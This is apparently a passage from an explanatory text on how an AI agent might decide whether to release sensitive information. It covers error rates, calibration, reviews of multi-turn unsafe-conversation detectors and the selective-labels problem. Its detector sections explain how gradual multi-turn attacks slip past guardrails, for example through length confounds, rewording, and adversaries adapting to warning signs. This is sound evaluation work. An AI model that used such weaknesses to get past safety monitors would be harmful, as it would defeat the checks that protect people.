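Over 10,000 requesters in the running example, an agent that releases after two clean looks refuses 3,528 of the 9,800 harmless people (36%) and releases to 32 of the 200 harmful ones (16%). It should track both error rates, because it could eliminate mistaken refusals by releasing to everybody, or mistaken releases by releasing to nobody. When the errors are weighted by their stakes, the refusals forgo 3,528 units of benefit and the mistaken releases cause 3,168 units of harm.

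The agent should also measure detection delay, using the harm already done by the time of the alarm. In the example of an item in four pieces, an alarm after the third piece still prevents 96 of the 99 units of harm, but an alarm one answer later prevents none.

The agent's estimates of p should also be calibrated, which means that among all the cases where it puts p at 0.5%, about 0.5% of the requesters are harmful. In the running example, the agent expects to gain 0.5 per release when it puts p at 0.5%. If the true figure is 2%, each release loses 1.0 on average.

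Calibration matters most near the disclosure threshold. The table shows what happens when the true p is three times the stated one.

| Stated p | True p | Agent's choice | Value it expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | Release | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | Release | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5% | 15% | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Only the error in the middle row leads to the wrong choice. A calibration score averaged over all cases can be excellent even when estimates near the threshold are badly wrong, so the agent should check the cases near the threshold separately.

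Checking a disclosure rule takes a lot of data. Suppose an auditor investigates people who received the information at a stated p of about 0.5%, and always discovers their true intent. If 1% of them were harmful, the chance of finding no harmful person among n people would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The auditor therefore needs about 300 investigations with no harmful cases to be fairly confident that the harmful share is below 1% and releasing is worthwhile. If investigations detect only one in ten of the harmful people, the auditor needs about 3,000.

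### Why a good test score can mislead

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) introduces MTAG-Probe, a model that flags unsafe conversations and marks the user's words that made them unsafe. In a test on 182 unsafe and 182 harmless conversations, the model flagged 78.6% of the unsafe ones (its recall) and 5.5% of the harmless ones. Of the conversations it flagged, 93.5% were unsafe (its precision).

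That precision depends on half the test conversations being unsafe. If one conversation in 1,000 were unsafe and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 1.4%. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 79 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 5,495 of the others. The police-referral example had the same problem.

Whether 1.4% is too low depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. If harmful intent were as common as unsafe conversations are here, and the detector were equally good at finding it, an alarm would raise p from 0.1% to 1.4%. That is just enough to justify refusing in the running example, where the threshold is 1%, but far too little to justify a report when the threshold is 20%.

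The decision to refuse is also sensitive to the false alarm rate. MTAG-Probe flagged 20.4% of 587 harmless conversations written to resemble dangerous ones. At that rate, an alarm raises p only to about 0.4%, so the agent should release despite the alarm. Subramanian and colleagues had set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in part of their development data. MTAG-Probe flagged 8.6% of the 105 harmless conversations in the matching part of the test set, but with so few conversations, the difference could be due to chance.

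The detector's recall is uncertain too. It caught between 16.8% and 45.2% of the attacks in three outside collections. Those tests included no harmless conversations, so they don't measure false alarms. The labels were also unreliable. Two people reviewed the 182 test conversations that automated judges had marked unsafe, and both agreed with the label in only 117.

Detecting unsafe conversations is also different from detecting harmful requesters. Subramanian and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the assistant goes along with an unsafe request, so a curious person testing the model's limits might produce one, while a person with harmful intent who is refused doesn't. In its main test, MTAG-Probe processed whole conversations, including the assistant's answers, so the test can't show whether an alarm would have come before the disclosure.

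### Scoring whole conversations

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether combining evidence across a conversation works better than judging each message alone.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for danger that builds up over messages that each look acceptable. The paper's system tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. It combines these signals with either a fixed weighted average or a small neural network that processes the turns in order.

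They generated 600 harmful conversations of three kinds and 600 harmless ones on matching topics. Every conversation had eight user turns, so a detector couldn't use the number of turns to tell them apart. They also had a language model reword the templates to check whether the network had just memorized phrases. Finally, they trained networks only on the synthetic conversations and tested them on 222 ordinary chats and 750 attacks they describe as human-written, all three turns long.

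The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of topic at any one turn | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fixed average of the three signals | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Network trained to ignore the kind of attack | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

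The network did much better than the fixed average, so how a detector combines its evidence matters a great deal. But part of the network's original score came from familiar wording, and it did badly on some kinds of attack missing from its training. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on two kinds of reworded attack and tested it on the third, it scored 0.16, 0.91 and 0.08, depending on which kind they left out. A score far below 0.5 means it usually rated the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks.

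The study also shows why conversation length matters. In an existing dataset, every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one. The fixed average separated the two groups almost perfectly, but so did counting turns. When the attacks were compared with ordinary chats that also had three turns, the fixed average's score fell to 0.08. SafeDream's length-matched pairs reduced this problem.

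Even when the network ranked conversations well, its alarm level didn't carry over to new data. On the human-written attacks, the level chosen on synthetic conversations caught 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. With the same network, a lower level would have caught 90% of the attacks and flagged 16.2% of the ordinary chats. If these rates held in the running example, an agent that released information to every requester the network didn't flag would lose about 6,080 units over 10,000 requesters at the original level and gain about 6,230 at the lower level.

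Alarm levels chosen on an expanded synthetic set with five kinds of attack had the opposite problem, flagging 80% of ordinary chats with one network and 100% with the other. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend setting the level on ordinary chats, so that it flags at most 1% of them. They report that their preferred network then caught every synthetic attack in the test. This result needs checking, because they also report that a slightly lower alarm level caught only 90%, and lowering the level can't make a detector catch fewer attacks. They also give two false alarm rates for one version on ordinary chats, 0% and 60%.

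The other study, *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Highflame, a company that sells AI security software. The DeepContext system updates a running summary of the conversation after each message and estimates the risk from that summary and the latest message. Albrethsen and colleagues compared it with nine other systems on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

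| System | Recall | Precision | Average turns before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 5.03 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 3.12 |

Qwen3Guard seems the fastest, but it missed almost two thirds of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it caught mainly the obvious ones. A detector's speed therefore means little unless we also know its recall. The figures also don't show whether the alarms came before the first harmful answer. Judging by its precision and recall, DeepContext flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks.

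The attacks in this comparison had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so a detector had more chances to raise an alarm on the attacks. The two groups also came largely from different datasets, and DeepContext had trained on other samples from some of the same sources. These factors may partly explain its lead over the other systems.

The studies support using evidence from earlier messages, but they don't settle how to combine it. Four language models that Albrethsen and colleagues used as detectors did no better with the full conversation than with its last five turns, and three of them did worse. But in Mishra and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini separated the synthetic conversations perfectly by reading them in full.

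To test which messages MTAG-Probe's "unsafe" verdicts depended on, Subramanian and colleagues deleted up to 15% of the user's words, choosing those the model scored as most incriminating. Deleting words only from messages before the last one reversed 35.7% of these verdicts, compared with 2.2% when words were deleted only from the last message. Yet a version without the component that relates messages to each other detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model. That version still pooled evidence from every message, which may have been enough for these conversations.

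The designers of simulated conversations decide which users are harmful and how those users behave; in CarryOnBench, for example, all users are harmless by design. The results therefore can't show the most important quantities, such as a signal's likelihood ratio among real people. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic conversations can't reproduce the full range of real ones, including their natural ambiguity and very long sessions.

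### When nobody sees the outcome

Testing a rule on real requesters is difficult because some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The known outcomes are a biased sample because the decisions being tested determined which outcomes could be observed.

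The problem is worse for disclosure than for lending. After a refusal, nobody learns what the requester would have done with the information. Even after a release, the requester may do harm that nobody traces back to the disclosure, whereas a lender at least notices a missed payment.

Suppose the agent in the running example traces one in ten harmful releases and assumes all other releases were harmless. The table shows the value over 10,000 requesters, before subtracting anything for the looks.

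| Rule | True value | Value the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −10,000 | +8,000 |
| Release after one clean look | −80 | +7,120 |
| Release after two clean looks | +3,104 | +5,984 |

Because the records leave out harm that was never traced to a disclosure, they reverse the ranking of the rules and make looser ones look better. An agent that learned from these records would keep loosening its rule until it released the information to everyone.

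Even if the agent traced every harm, it would learn more about stricter rules than about looser ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from experience with small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that an AI system would have rejected, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record for loans that the officer rejected and the system would have approved.

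Suppose the agent requires two clean looks and considers requiring only one. It would then release to 1,616 more people, and it has no outcome data for them. The change could gain anything from 1,616 units, if all of them were harmless, down to a loss of 159,984, if all were harmful. It would actually lose 3,184 units, but the agent can't tell that from its records alone.

The data also go out of date when requesters adapt. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models both problems together. A decision maker publishes a rule, people respond to it, and the decision maker then sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Outcomes collected before requesters learned the rule may therefore be a poor guide to how it works now.

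### Ways to recover some of the missing outcomes

Audits can reduce the number of harms that nobody traces. The agent's owner can investigate a random sample of releases, or ask the people whose data the agent handed over whether anything happened to them. Investigating only complaints would miss the harms that nobody connected to the agent. Auditors can also pose as requesters with a known purpose. This measures refusals directly, but only for the behavior the auditors thought to imitate.

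Expert labels can fill in some of the outcomes missing after refusals. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose relying on experts' judgments where the experts are consistent with one another. They explain that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. These corrections typically give extra weight to released cases that resemble the refused ones, but no such cases exist if the agent always refuses that kind of request.

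*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version of the method in simulations modelled on child-abuse hotlines, where workers learn the outcome only for reports they follow up. That version did best in every setting except the one where the method is known to fail, though experts who agree can still all be wrong.

When some reviewers are stricter than others, comparing their decisions on similar requests also provides information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one reviewer rejects might have gone to another who would have accepted it. This works best when cases are assigned to reviewers at random. If the strictest reviewer gets the difficult requests, the comparison is no longer fair.

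A randomized trial of two rules is stronger evidence. Suppose an agent assigns requesters to the rules by chance, so that each group contains about the same number of harmless people, M. Under either rule,

harmless people refused = M − harmless people released.

M is unknown, but it cancels when the agent subtracts the number of harmless people one rule refuses from the number the other refuses. If one rule releases to 1,568 fewer harmless people, it must refuse 1,568 more. The agent can therefore find this difference without learning anything about the people refused. In the running example, requiring a second clean look refuses 1,568 more harmless people and stops 48 more harmful ones, for a gain of 48 × 99 − 1,568 = 3,184 units.

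*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result and applies it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Automatically following its recommendations would have done worse on two of the three outcomes (missed court dates and new violent crimes).

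The method assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision in that case, and disclosure can break this assumption. Someone refused under one rule may open another account and get the information under the other, or a person who receives it may post it publicly. The agent should therefore assign each person, rather than each request, to a rule. It still needs audits, because a harmful release that nobody traces will count as harmless.

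Experiments of this kind belong in low-stakes cases. Suppose the agent releases an item at random to 100 people who have shown the warning sign twice, for whom p is 15.5%. The average total loss is about 55 units if H is 9 and about 1,450 if H is 99. Results from the less dangerous item may not predict what happens with the more dangerous one, because a patient adversary will behave well until the stakes are high. For dangerous items, the agent can randomize which questions it asks or how long it waits, while keeping its standard for release unchanged.

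Appeals give another partial view of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The reversals were about 4.2% of the appeals but 0.14% of the bans. If everyone who was wrongly banned had appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.14%. If mistakes were equally common among people who didn't appeal, about 46,000 bans would have been wrong. The company could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

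The number of bans alone is a poor measure of accuracy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's July update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. More abuse, better detection and more false alarms could each cause such an increase.

Following up successful appeals may be more informative. When a company restores an account, it can see what the user does next, which it couldn't have seen if the ban had stood. These users aren't typical of everyone it banned, because they chose to appeal and convinced a reviewer. But if many of them go on to cause harm, the company is probably reversing bans too easily.

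### Symptoms of a bad rule

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Releases just below the threshold lead to more harm than the stated p predicts | The base rate is too low, or the agent is counting one reassuring signal twice |
| Most alarms are false, although precision was high in testing | The test set contained a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does |
| Alarms usually come after the harmful answer | The alarm level is too high, or the detector needs the answer in order to recognize the danger |
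| Long harmless conversations set off alarms | The attacks in the training data were longer than the harmless conversations |
| Rewording a request changes the decision | The agent is reacting to vocabulary |
| Warning signs become rarer but harm does not | Harmful requesters have learned what the agent looks for |
| New warning signs from a long-standing user have no effect | Old evidence of good behavior outweighs recent evidence |
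| Every answer looks acceptable, but together they reveal the dangerous item | The agent is not tracking cumulative leakage |
| Successful appeals come mostly from one group of users | A signal that is common in that group has too high a likelihood ratio |
| The records show almost no harm, even after the agent loosens its rule | Nobody is tracing what happens after a release |
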